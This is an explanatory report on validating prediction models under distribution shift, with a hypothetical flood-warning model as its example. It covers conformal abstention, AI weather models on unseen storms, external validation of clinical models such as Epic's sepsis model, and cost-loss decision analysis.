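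### Abstention and tuning

Weighted conformal prediction responded to the change mainly by abstaining. Its abstention rate averaged 85% under hard shift and reached 98% in the extrapolation problems, where abstaining is the right response. The intervals it did give were not always safe to rely on. For old concrete, it gave intervals in about eight cases per run, 3% of the total, and they contained only 67% of the outcomes. Under the two conditional shifts, it gave intervals more often, and they contained 97% and 95% of the outcomes. However, its coverage guarantee doesn't apply to those shifts, and coverage might have been lower with a different fault or a colder winter.

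The method also abstained under soft shift, on up to 76% of cases in the smallest dataset. One might blame errors in the estimated weights. The team checked this on six datasets where it had created the shift itself and so knew the exact weights. With exact weights the method abstained slightly more, on 28% of cases instead of 26%. The cause was the shortage of relevant calibration data, which the effective sample size measures as

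(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The town weighted its 99 calibration days for a wetter winter, giving each of the 19 wet days a weight of 2.5 and each of the 80 dry days a weight of 0.625. The effective sample size is therefore 97.5²/150 ≈ 63 days. In the study, abstention became common when the effective sample size fell to a few tens. Developers who weight their data should report their effective sample size.

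Tuning didn't help under hard shift either. For each method, dataset and run, the team compared how much tuning improved the interval score on held-out training data with how much it improved the score in the test. The rank correlation between the two improvements was 0.33 for random splits and 0.40 for soft shift, but only 0.04 for hard shift, where the tuned settings beat the defaults 49% of the time. Validation data from familiar conditions can't be used to identify the settings that work in unfamiliar ones, so a developer who expects the model to extrapolate should stress-test several configurations, not only the one that scored best in validation.

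### How trees, Gaussian processes and ensembles fail

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of thresholds and gives every case in the same final group the same forecast. If the river model's highest threshold is 50 millimeters of rain, it will forecast the same peak, with the same interval, for 60 millimeters and for 160. In the building data, the average heating load at 40% glazing was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square meter, but the quantile forest still predicted 22.8, the value it had learned at 25%. Coverage for the tree-based methods was 2% to 4% there and zero for fast yachts. Conformal calibration doesn't correct this, because it widens the interval by an amount learned from cases where the trees forecast well.

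A Gaussian process widens its intervals as it moves away from the data, but by an amount that depends on its kernel, the formula for how quickly the correlation between two outcomes weakens as their inputs grow further apart. On the ship turbine data, the default kernel gave 100% coverage, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of the outcome, too wide to help anyone make a decision. After the team chose kernels by validation on the training data, the conformal version's coverage fell from 100% to 54% on the turbine data and rose from 25% to 72% on the buildings data. The choice was close to a guess, because the training data contain no information about which kernel suits the region beyond them.

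The predictions of an ensemble's networks differ more when the inputs are unlike the training data, and under hard shift the ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger. The median rank correlation between width and error was 0.65, but coverage was only 60% because the intervals did not widen enough. An ensemble may therefore still help an officer identify the most doubtful nights even when its stated probabilities are wrong. Multiplying all the widths by a constant factor might restore coverage, but Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted on old data would work under new conditions.

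Keeping all of a machine's readings in one set matters even when conditions don't change. When the team divided each jet engine's readings between training and calibration, the calibration errors came out too small. Coverage on new engines was two to six points lower than with a split by whole engine, and up to 12 points lower in the worst band of remaining life. The intervals were also 10% to 30% narrower, which would have made the faulty version look like the better product. The same reasoning calls for splitting the river data by storm.

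Each dataset in the study has a single variable and a single threshold, and three of the seven come from simulators. The team limited each training set to 3,000 examples and tested only 95% intervals for one quantity at a time. The significance tests show that the losses recur across runs on these datasets, not that they will occur on others, so the 40% to 75% range does not predict how the river model would perform. The mechanisms generalize better, especially for trees, whose flat forecasts follow from how they work. Lawal and colleagues conclude that any assurance beyond the data must come from physical constraints, a few measurements in the new conditions or a decision not to rely on the model there.

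### AI weather models and unseen storms

Weather forecasting offers a harder test, because AI weather models learn from decades of global data and already compete with the best physical simulations. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment on one such model, FourCastNet. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the records. To create one artificially, the researchers removed from the training data every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed about a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the stronger half of the scale. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data, or on data that had lost a random quarter but kept the strong storms.

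The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The versions of the model trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they tended to underestimate the storms' strength. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the team started it from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Yet all the versions were about equally accurate for ordinary global weather and weaker cyclones, so the usual scores would not have revealed this failure.

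FourCastNet gives a single forecast, so the team made an ensemble by running five separately trained copies of the model from 51 slightly different starting states. This gave 255 forecasts for each storm and starting time. None of the forecasts from the version trained without strong storms realistically reached the observed minimum pressure. The ensemble's spread therefore did not indicate the danger, because every member had the same gap in its training data.

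In a further experiment, the team removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. The model could still forecast some of them there, apparently by drawing on similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, because different physical processes drive them. This is a reason for a town without large floods in its records to train its model on data from other rivers, provided their floods arise in the same way.

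*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the high-resolution physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The record-breaking events were all the cases in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place on land broke its record for that month since 1979, including 162,751 heat records. The AI models were mostly more accurate over all days, but on the records the physical model had smaller errors at nearly every lead time. The AI models fell further short the more an event exceeded the old record.

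All the AI models in this comparison were deterministic, meaning they give one value and no probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this makes the comparison unfair. A model that learns by minimizing squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes. If a river has an even chance of peaking at 2 or 4 meters, such a model would forecast 3 meters and never 4, even if it had learned the odds perfectly. A single run of a physical simulation would show 4 meters about half the time.

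Zhang and colleagues had partly allowed for this. They raised and lowered each model's forecasts by various amounts and compared the trade-off between missed records and false alarms, and the physical model still did better. They also found that the AI models' errors grew with the size of the record, which they read as a sign of failed extrapolation. But one would expect the same pattern from forecasts of an average, so their data don't cleanly separate the two explanations.

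Wessel and colleagues instead compared probabilistic forecasts of heat on land in 2022. They tested two AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's ensemble of 50 physics-based simulations, both raw and after a standard statistical correction. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record occurred and 0 if it did not.

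| Result for heat records | Raw physical ensemble | Corrected physical ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over the raw ensemble, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Observed records for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records hotter than every member of the ensemble, 12 hours to five days ahead | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

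The AI models forecast records better than either version of the physical model, and their probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. This is strong evidence that AI models can usefully forecast unprecedented heat, but it covers only one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble. A local record may also be less new to these models than it seems. A temperature that London has never reached is ordinary in Madrid, and Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests that a global model can apply what it learns from one region to another.

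The result also depends on which temperature data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's estimate of the weather at each moment, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. When the team scored the forecasts against ERA5, most of the AI models' advantage disappeared, and at some hours the physical ensemble was better at forecasting whether a record would occur. When scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, by 7% to 19% in the Brier score for records. A town would have the same problem if its gauge and the high-water marks on the bridge disagreed about which nights were floods.

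Results for cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 storms in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the team could score. But FGN and GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, underestimated the strongest winds up to intermediate lead times, and their ensembles still had calibration errors. Such a model would help a council decide where to evacuate, but might mislead it about whether a roof will hold. The team included only storms that reached hurricane strength, so the study provides no evidence about false alarms. The training data also included earlier strong cyclones, so the study doesn't show how the models would handle a kind of storm absent from that data.

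Position forecasts also have weaknesses. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the deterministic Pangu-Weather beat physical models on cyclone tracks overall from 2020 to 2024 but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. The debate over record-breaking events also remains open, since Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic AI models too.

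### Stress tests for the river

The river's developers can create several changes from the records they have, though each test leaves something open:

| Change | How to test it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A wetter winter | Give wet days more weight when averaging the scores | Kinds of wet day that the records lack |
| Rain beyond the record | Train on days up to 40 millimeters and test on wetter ones | What happens above 80 millimeters |
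| Snowmelt | Remove all snowmelt days from training and test on them | Heavy rain during a thaw, if the records contain none |
| New rules at the dam | Train on the years before an earlier change of rules and test on the years after it | Changes unlike the earlier one |
| A broken rain gauge | Blank out or freeze one gauge's readings on storm days | Faults that produce plausible readings |

Such tests can be informative even when they are small, because the failures are often large. Suppose the developers test 20 independent wet days and allow up to four misses. A model whose coverage had fallen to 56%, the average of the 11 methods under hard shift in the study by Lawal and colleagues, would pass only about 2% of the time. The 20 wettest days in one winter will come from a handful of storms, so they won't be independent and the real test will be weaker, though still worth running. The developers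 should also test the simple baselines on the same days. If the model does badly beyond 40 millimeters but the hydrologist's rule does worse, the town may still prefer the model.

When the records contain no suitable event, developers can construct one. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the recorded starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, to produce a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. In their weather model, the altered storm followed a similar track to Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found similar variants of four other hurricanes. A hydrologist could use such a storm to look for conditions in which the flood model gives no warning. Any failure would be worth investigating, but because the outcome is itself simulated, a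 success would show only that the two models agree.

The dated document should also cover the stress tests, including how often the model may abstain in each. If the model fails a test and the developers can't fix the problem, the town must exclude that condition from the claim. A pass shows only that the model coped with that change, at the severity tested, on the days tested. The five changes in the table can occur in ten pairs, and a model that copes with snowmelt and a broken gauge separately may fail when the gauge breaks during a thaw.

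Passing the tests also reveals little about changes that nobody thought to test. If a landslide narrows the channel below the town next winter, the rain readings will look normal, the model will give its usual intervals and the water will rise higher than before. Someone in the town therefore needs the authority to stop using the forecasts when the river behaves in a way that the records can't explain, however many tests the model has passed.

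## Testing at new sites and in later years

External validation tests a model on data from another river, or from a later winter on the same one. These data reflect changes that nobody chose for a stress test, such as soil that drains faster or a technician who reads the gauge at a different hour. The town needs a test on data from a later winter because it will use the model next winter. A second town that wants to adopt the model also needs evidence from other rivers.

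### From a frozen model to a local test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the model. This covers the fitted parameters, the preparation of the inputs, the interval widths and the 5% warning threshold.
2. Choose several sites and a later period before seeing any results from them. The sites should differ in the ways that future users' rivers will. Five rain-fed rivers are a poor choice if a mountain town is interested.
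3. Report every site and every winter separately, with the number of floods in each.
4. Estimate how much the results vary between sites, because that determines what the next site can expect.
5. Test the model on the next site's own records before anyone there relies on it.

Testing the model on a new river over the original winters leaves the weather unchanged, while the soil and gauge stay the same if it is tested on the original river in a later winter. The most demanding test uses both a new river and later winters. If the model fails that test, the developers will need the two simpler ones to find out why.

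### Five rivers and a sixth

Suppose the developers freeze the river model and test it on five rivers it never trained on. Its 90% intervals contain 91%, 88%, 93%, 79% and 86% of the peaks. Mean coverage is 87.4%, and the standard deviation between rivers is 5.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is

0.874 ± 2.78 × 0.054/√5, or about 0.81 to 0.94.

This describes the average over all rivers of this kind. A sixth town wants to know about its own river, so it needs a prediction interval, in which the unknown outcome is the model's coverage at the next site:

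0.874 ± 2.78 × 0.054 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 0.71 to 1.04.

Coverage can't exceed 100%, so coverage on the sixth river could be anywhere from 71% to 100%. Testing more rivers narrows the interval for the mean much faster than the interval for the next river. With 20 rivers and the same spread, the interval for the mean would be 85% to 90%, but coverage on the next river could still be anywhere from 76% to 99%.

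Both formulas treat the rivers as random draws from a normal distribution and weight them equally. The factor 2.78 comes from the t distribution and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only five values. The impossible upper limit suggests that the normal approximation fits poorly here. Repeating the calculation with the logarithm of the odds, which keeps coverage between 0 and 1, gives a range of 63% to 97%. The lower limit therefore depends substantially on the method, so the dated document should specify which one to use.

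Some of the spread is due to chance. If each river's record held 100 independent days, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which leaves about 4.3 points for real differences between rivers. If each record carried only as much information as 33 independent days, as in the earlier calculation for the town's river, chance would produce 5.8 points, more than the observed spread, so the five rivers might not differ at all. The developers therefore need long records from each river as well as many rivers.

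They should still look closely at the fourth river, where the intervals missed twice as often as they should. If it is the only one fed by snowmelt, a mountain town should plan for coverage nearer 79% than 87%. With a single case, though, snowmelt is only a guess at the explanation, and testing more snow-fed rivers would help check it.

### Leaving out one site at a time

Developers who already have records from five rivers can learn how a model might perform at new sites before they freeze anything. In leave-one-site-out validation, they train the model on four rivers and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each river has been tested once. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) recommend this method during development in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, where they call it internal–external cross-validation.

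The usual precautions against leakage apply to the river left out. A storm that crossed several of the rivers must not appear in both the training and test data.

The five results come from five slightly different models. They show how well this way of building a model works on a new river, but the finished model, trained on all five rivers, has not been tested at a new site. The developers also chose the rivers, often because the records were easy to get, so these rivers may vary less than those of future users. An outside test of the finished model, with no further changes to it, is still necessary.

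### Why no model is simply "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues regard an external validation as a snapshot of one population, in one place, at one time. A good result applies to that setting and doesn't justify calling the model "validated" in general. They give three reasons: patients differ between places, measurements differ between places, and both change over time.

Even hospitals of the same type treat different patients. In a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centers had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% at other centers. The c-statistic, or area under the curve, measures discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk. The models' c-statistics ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centers and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

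Discrimination can fall simply because the new patients resemble one another, which makes them harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite an evaluation of 104 models for heart and circulatory disease, in which the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the more uniform patients, though a hospital with such patients still gets the weaker ranking.

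Differences in measurement can be harder to notice. Researchers trained a network to detect hip fractures on X-rays, and it reached a c-statistic of 0.78 on test images from the same sites. The figure fell to 0.67 when they compared fractures only with non-fractures from similar patients. It fell to 0.52, close to guessing, when they also matched hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Much of the network's apparent skill probably came from these hospital details.

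Better measurements can also make a model perform worse. Suppose a town replaces an hourly river gauge with one that takes a reading every five minutes. The new gauge will catch short peaks that the old one missed, so recorded peaks will rise, but the model will still forecast the lower peaks it was trained on.

Van Calster and colleagues also criticize two common rules for declaring success. A model passes the first if the confidence interval for its new c-statistic contains the original value, and the second if the new c-statistic exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. Small studies satisfy the first rule most easily because their confidence intervals are wide. The chest-drainage model would pass the first rule even though it predicted too few drains at the second hospital.

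### A COVID-19 model in 24 cohorts

The first two reasons would matter little if performance varied only slightly between places. An unusually broad test of a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19 suggests that the variation can be large. Researchers applied the model to 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, ranging in size from 25 to 25,056. Van Calster and colleagues report these results:

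| Measure | Ideal value | Pooled result | 95% prediction interval for a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 1 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Ratio of observed to expected deaths | 1 | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

The pooled ratio of 0.65 means 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. But a new hospital could not assume the model would overestimate its deaths. At the lower end of the interval, the model would predict more than four deaths for each one that occurred, and at the upper end it would predict only about half the deaths that occurred.

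The slope varied much less. Its whole interval lies below 1, so the model's predicted risks are too extreme at almost all hospitals. The developers could correct this once for all hospitals by moving high and low risks toward the middle. They can't do the same for the average risk, because the size and even the direction of that error depend on the hospital. Testing at many sites therefore also helps separate faults in the model from faults each user must correct locally.

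### Calibration can drift while the ranking holds

EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011:

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Ratio of observed to expected deaths | 0.73 | 0.37 |

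Over the same years, the c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Predicted risks rose because patients were getting older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, but the death rate fell, presumably because care improved. Better care can lower everyone's risk while the oldest and sickest patients remain the most likely to die, so a model can still rank patients correctly even when its predicted risks have become too high.

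The usual fix is to recalibrate the model. As a rough calculation, multiplying every patient's predicted odds of death by 0.35 would lower the average predicted risk from 7.6% to 2.8%. A predicted risk of 20% would become about 8%, and the ranking of patients would not change. The same calculation for the start of the period gives a factor of 0.72, so a hospital that recalibrated in 2001 and then left the model alone would have overstated the odds about twofold by 2011.

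Using a more flexible model does not evidently prevent its risk estimates from becoming less accurate over time. Researchers built several models of acute kidney injury on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The c-statistics stayed near 0.75, but all the models, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury became less common. Doctors can also cause a model to overestimate risk by acting on its warnings and preventing the events it predicted.

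Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to changes in place and time. For the river, checking only that the model still gives wetter days a higher flood probability would therefore miss the most likely fault, poor calibration. An average over ten winters can also hide a trend, which is another reason to report each winter separately.

### Intensive-care models at new hospitals

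Van Calster and colleagues chose cases that illustrate an argument, so those cases don't show how models usually perform. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, looked for every study that used machine learning to predict when intensive-care patients would deteriorate. Of 572 studies, only 84 included a test at a hospital that had supplied no development data.

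The area under the curve was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospitals (95% interval for the average, 0.027 to 0.052). Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, a much wider range than chance would explain. While 5.5% of the models gained more than 0.05, about half lost more than 0.05, so a developer who allowed only for the average loss would often allow too little.

The review's weaknesses affect the average in both directions. It recorded the algorithm that did best in each study's internal test. Picking the highest of several scores exaggerates performance, so a retest at the original hospital would probably have shown part of the loss too. But two public US databases supplied data for 70 of the 84 studies and all the data for 36, so many of the "new hospitals" were the same ones. The comparison also covers only the area under the curve, and the accuracy of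 the stated risks may have fallen more.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, found that 14 of 47 studies tested their models on outside data. One model had an area under the curve of 0.799 on its own data, 0.763 on one outside dataset and 0.676 on another. Developers who tested it only on the first outside dataset would have concluded that it worked nearly as well elsewhere.

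### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems' medical-records software, which many US hospitals use, includes a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters from only three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

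In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays it flagged.

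Epic disputed the findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning that hospitals should do first. Epic added that their threshold was low and suited a rapid-response team, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also pointed to the 183 patients, whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

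A higher threshold could have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed at least as many cases of sepsis. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the area under the curve, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Identifying the 183 patients is a real benefit, but whether it justifies nearly 7,000 alerts depends on how much each alert burdens the staff.

Part of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when doctors intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. A later study, reported in University of Michigan's *Widely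 used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), supports this concern. It found that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

At hospitals other than Michigan, the model also performed worse than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 sets of results and obtained an area under the curve of 0.65. Nine came from one hospital network and ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the other two came from Michigan. According to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Applied to the 11 results, the formula for the sixth river gives a range for another hospital from 0.50, which is no better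 than guessing, to 0.79, which matches the performance Epic had reported. The true range may be wider because the 11 results are not independent.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each health system can tune or train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Because no site ran the new version untuned, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the tuning and how much from the new design.

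Even after tuning, one site had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. The test also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest meant catching about 42% of all cases.

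Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at a Massachusetts hospital group that had trained it on local data. The area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The choice of definition mattered almost as much as the choice of hospital in the four-system study. The river model's developers would face the same problem if one town counted a flood when the gauge passed a mark and another when water entered a house. The Massachusetts team found no drift, but their test lasted less than six months, whereas EuroSCORE's drift built up over a decade.

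### Local tests and outside evidence

A buyer may wonder why anyone should pay for tests elsewhere if a model has to be tested at each site anyway and tuning it there helps. The second version of Epic's model gives this view some support. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) advises local validation for every clinical risk alert, and Van Calster and colleagues also recommend it, along with monitoring and regular updates. A large, recent local test is the most relevant evidence available for deciding whether to switch a model on at one hospital or in one town.

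Rockenschaub and colleagues reply that models intended only for the hospital that developed them are rare, so developers should judge a model by its accuracy across the range of hospitals that may use it. That suits a developer deciding whether to offer a model at all, but outside evidence is also useful to a single hospital deciding whether to buy one. The hip-fracture network would have done well in local tests until the hospital replaced its scanners, and only then would the shortcut have come to light. Testing at hospitals with other equipment can reveal such a weakness earlier.

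Small sites also have too little data of their own, as the town does with its two floods. Outside results can fill part of the gap. Suppose the sixth town tests the model on 100 independent days and finds coverage of 80%, with a standard error of 4.0 points. If the other five rivers' records also had 100 independent days each, they suggest 87.4% for a new river, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives

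(0.80/0.040² + 0.874/0.049²)/(1/0.040² + 1/0.049²) ≈ 0.83,

with a standard error of 3.1 points. To get that precision from its own river alone, the town would have needed about 165 days.

One good result from one outside site adds less, though it does count against the worry that the model works only where its developers built it. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the model would pass on 90% of rivers or on only 50%. A single pass raises the probability of the better case from 50% to

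0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%.

But a single site gives no estimate of the spread between sites, and two give only a very imprecise one. If the developers had tested only the first two rivers, where coverage was 91% and 88%, the formula would give a range of 56% to 100% for coverage at the next river.

A single result is also weaker evidence if the developers could choose which one to publish. Some journals require every paper on a new model to include "an external validation", and Van Calster and colleagues warn that this may encourage researchers to report one favorable setting, which in the river example would be the river with 93%. Van Calster and colleagues would find good, consistent results from tens of varied locations very reassuring, but those results would not guarantee that the model works at the next location.

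The combined estimate of 83% also relies on the sixth river being like the other five. If snowmelt feeds the sixth river and rain feeds the others, the results from the other five raise the estimate without good reason. The town should then rely on its own 80%, with its wider margin of error.

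## Testing the decisions made from the forecasts

The town's 5% warning threshold comes from its costs. With a flood probability of p, leaving the barriers down has an expected cost of p times $1 million, so the $50,000 for protection is the cheaper choice when

p × $1,000,000 > $50,000, or p > $50,000/$1,000,000 = 5%.

The cost–loss rule is to act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If crews get the barriers up in time for only nine floods in ten, the barriers prevent an average loss of $900,000 per flood, and the threshold rises to 5.6%.

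Suppose the model gives a 3% flood probability on an evening when the true figure is 10%. The officer leaves the barriers down and accepts an expected loss of $100,000, when $50,000 would have bought protection. The error therefore costs an expected $50,000 that day. Other errors have very different costs:

| Forecast | True probability | Decision | Expected cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | Barriers down | None |
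| 3% | 6% | Barriers down | $10,000 |
| 3% | 10% | Barriers down | $50,000 |
| 8% | 2% | Barriers up | $30,000 |
| 30% | 60% | Barriers up | None |

An error costs money only when the forecast and the true probability lie on opposite sides of 5%. Small errors can cost money only near that threshold, so calibration matters most there, but large errors can cost money further away. A forecast of 1% when the true probability is 40% would cost an expected $350,000, so testers should also look for floods on days when the forecast probability was very low.

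The rule minimizes average cost, which may not be the town's only aim. A town that could not afford to rebuild after a $1 million loss might reasonably put up the barriers at 3%.

### What the 100 days were worth

Applying these costs to the test record gives the following totals:

| Policy | Protection | Flood losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Always protect | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
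| Follow the model (eight warnings) | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| The same, had the model missed one flood | $350,000 | $1 million | $1.35 million |
| The same, had it missed both | $300,000 | $2 million | $2.3 million |

Following the model would have saved $1.6 million compared with never protecting, but this estimate depends on two events. Missing one flood would have cut the saving to $650,000, and missing two would have left the town $300,000 worse off than without a model.

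Catching two floods out of two is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22%. At that rate, the expected total cost is about $1.9 million, and the saving shrinks to about $125,000. The model would still save money, because a flood costs 20 times as much as protection, but only if floods stay as frequent. If the next 100 days bring six false warnings and no flood, the town will have spent $300,000 on protection it didn't need.

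Never protecting is also an easy policy to beat. If a simple rainfall rule had predicted both floods with 12 warnings, it would have cost $600,000. The model would have saved $200,000 compared with that rule, an eighth of what it saved compared with never protecting.

### Net benefit and decision curves

People who share a forecast often disagree about costs, or can't put a price on the harm. Net benefit lets testers compare policies without using money:

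net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

Here TP is the number of correct warnings, FP the number of false ones, n the number of days and t the threshold probability. The last factor is the penalty for a false warning. At 5% it is 1/19, because a false warning wastes $50,000 and a correct one saves $950,000 after the cost of protection. For the river model, the net benefit is

2/100 − (6/100) × (1/19) ≈ 0.017.

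Multiplying the unrounded value by 100 days and $950,000 gives the $1.6 million saving again. Never protecting always has a net benefit of zero.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, with comparison curves for always and never acting. Abdelqader and colleagues write that serious papers on clinical prediction are now expected to include one. The river model's curve might run through these points, where only the counts at 5% come from the test:

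| Threshold | Warnings | Floods caught | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of always protecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 8 | 2 | 0.017 | −0.032 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | 0.017 | −0.089 |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 0.006 | −0.400 |

A hospital on the riverbank, which might act at a 1% chance of flooding, gains something from protecting every night and a little more from using the model. A warehouse owner with a threshold of 30% gains much less from the model. If the model's curve is above the others at every threshold anyone considers reasonable, users can choose the model without agreeing on the costs. The curve is based on the same two floods as the dollar figures, so plotting it over more thresholds adds no evidence.

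The method makes a single number, t, stand for all the costs. It assumes that every correct warning saves the same amount, though a higher flood does more damage, and that every false warning costs the same. Abdelqader and colleagues point out that a false sepsis alert costs nursing time and unnecessary antibiotics and also makes staff tire of later alerts. Suppose each false flood warning lowers the chance that crews turn out in time for the next flood by two percentage points. That adds $20,000 to its cost, and the threshold rises to

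$70,000/($70,000 + $950,000) ≈ 6.9%.

### When the model gives no forecast

When a model abstains, somebody still has to decide about the barriers. Suppose testers compare two models over 1,000 days with 20 floods:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a forecast | 900 | 1,000 |
| Floods on those days | 4 | 20 |
| Floods it warned of | 4 (100%) | 17 (85%) |
| Floods on days without a forecast | 16 | 0 |

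Model A has a perfect record because it made forecasts only for the easy cases. If a hydrologist takes over when it abstains and catches half of the other 16 floods, the town gets a warning before 12 of the 20 floods, or 60%. To reach 90%, the hydrologist would have to catch 14 of the 16, and floods that are hard for the model to forecast may well be hard for a person too.

The cost–loss rule also applies to the days without a forecast. Floods came on 16% of them, far above the 5% threshold, so the town should put up the barriers whenever model A abstains, unless it has better information. This would cost $5 million over the 100 days and prevent $16 million in losses. Software that treats "no forecast" as "no warning" would leave the barriers down, and the town would take those losses. A hydrologist who gave 20 false warnings on those days would have to catch at least 13 of the 16 floods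 to cost the town less than the automatic rule. But the automatic rule would give 84 false alarms in five or six winters, enough to make people lose patience with it.

The average abstention rate doesn't show how many people the fallback needs. Suppose one hydrologist covers five towns, and the model abstains for each town on 10% of evenings. If the abstentions were independent, three or more towns would need help on the same evening about once in 117 evenings. If the same storms caused all the abstentions, all five towns would need help at once on one evening in ten. The test report should therefore give the largest number of simultaneous abstentions and the longest run of them. Both can rise sharply when conditions change, as they would have for the method that abstained on 85% of cases in the engineering tests.

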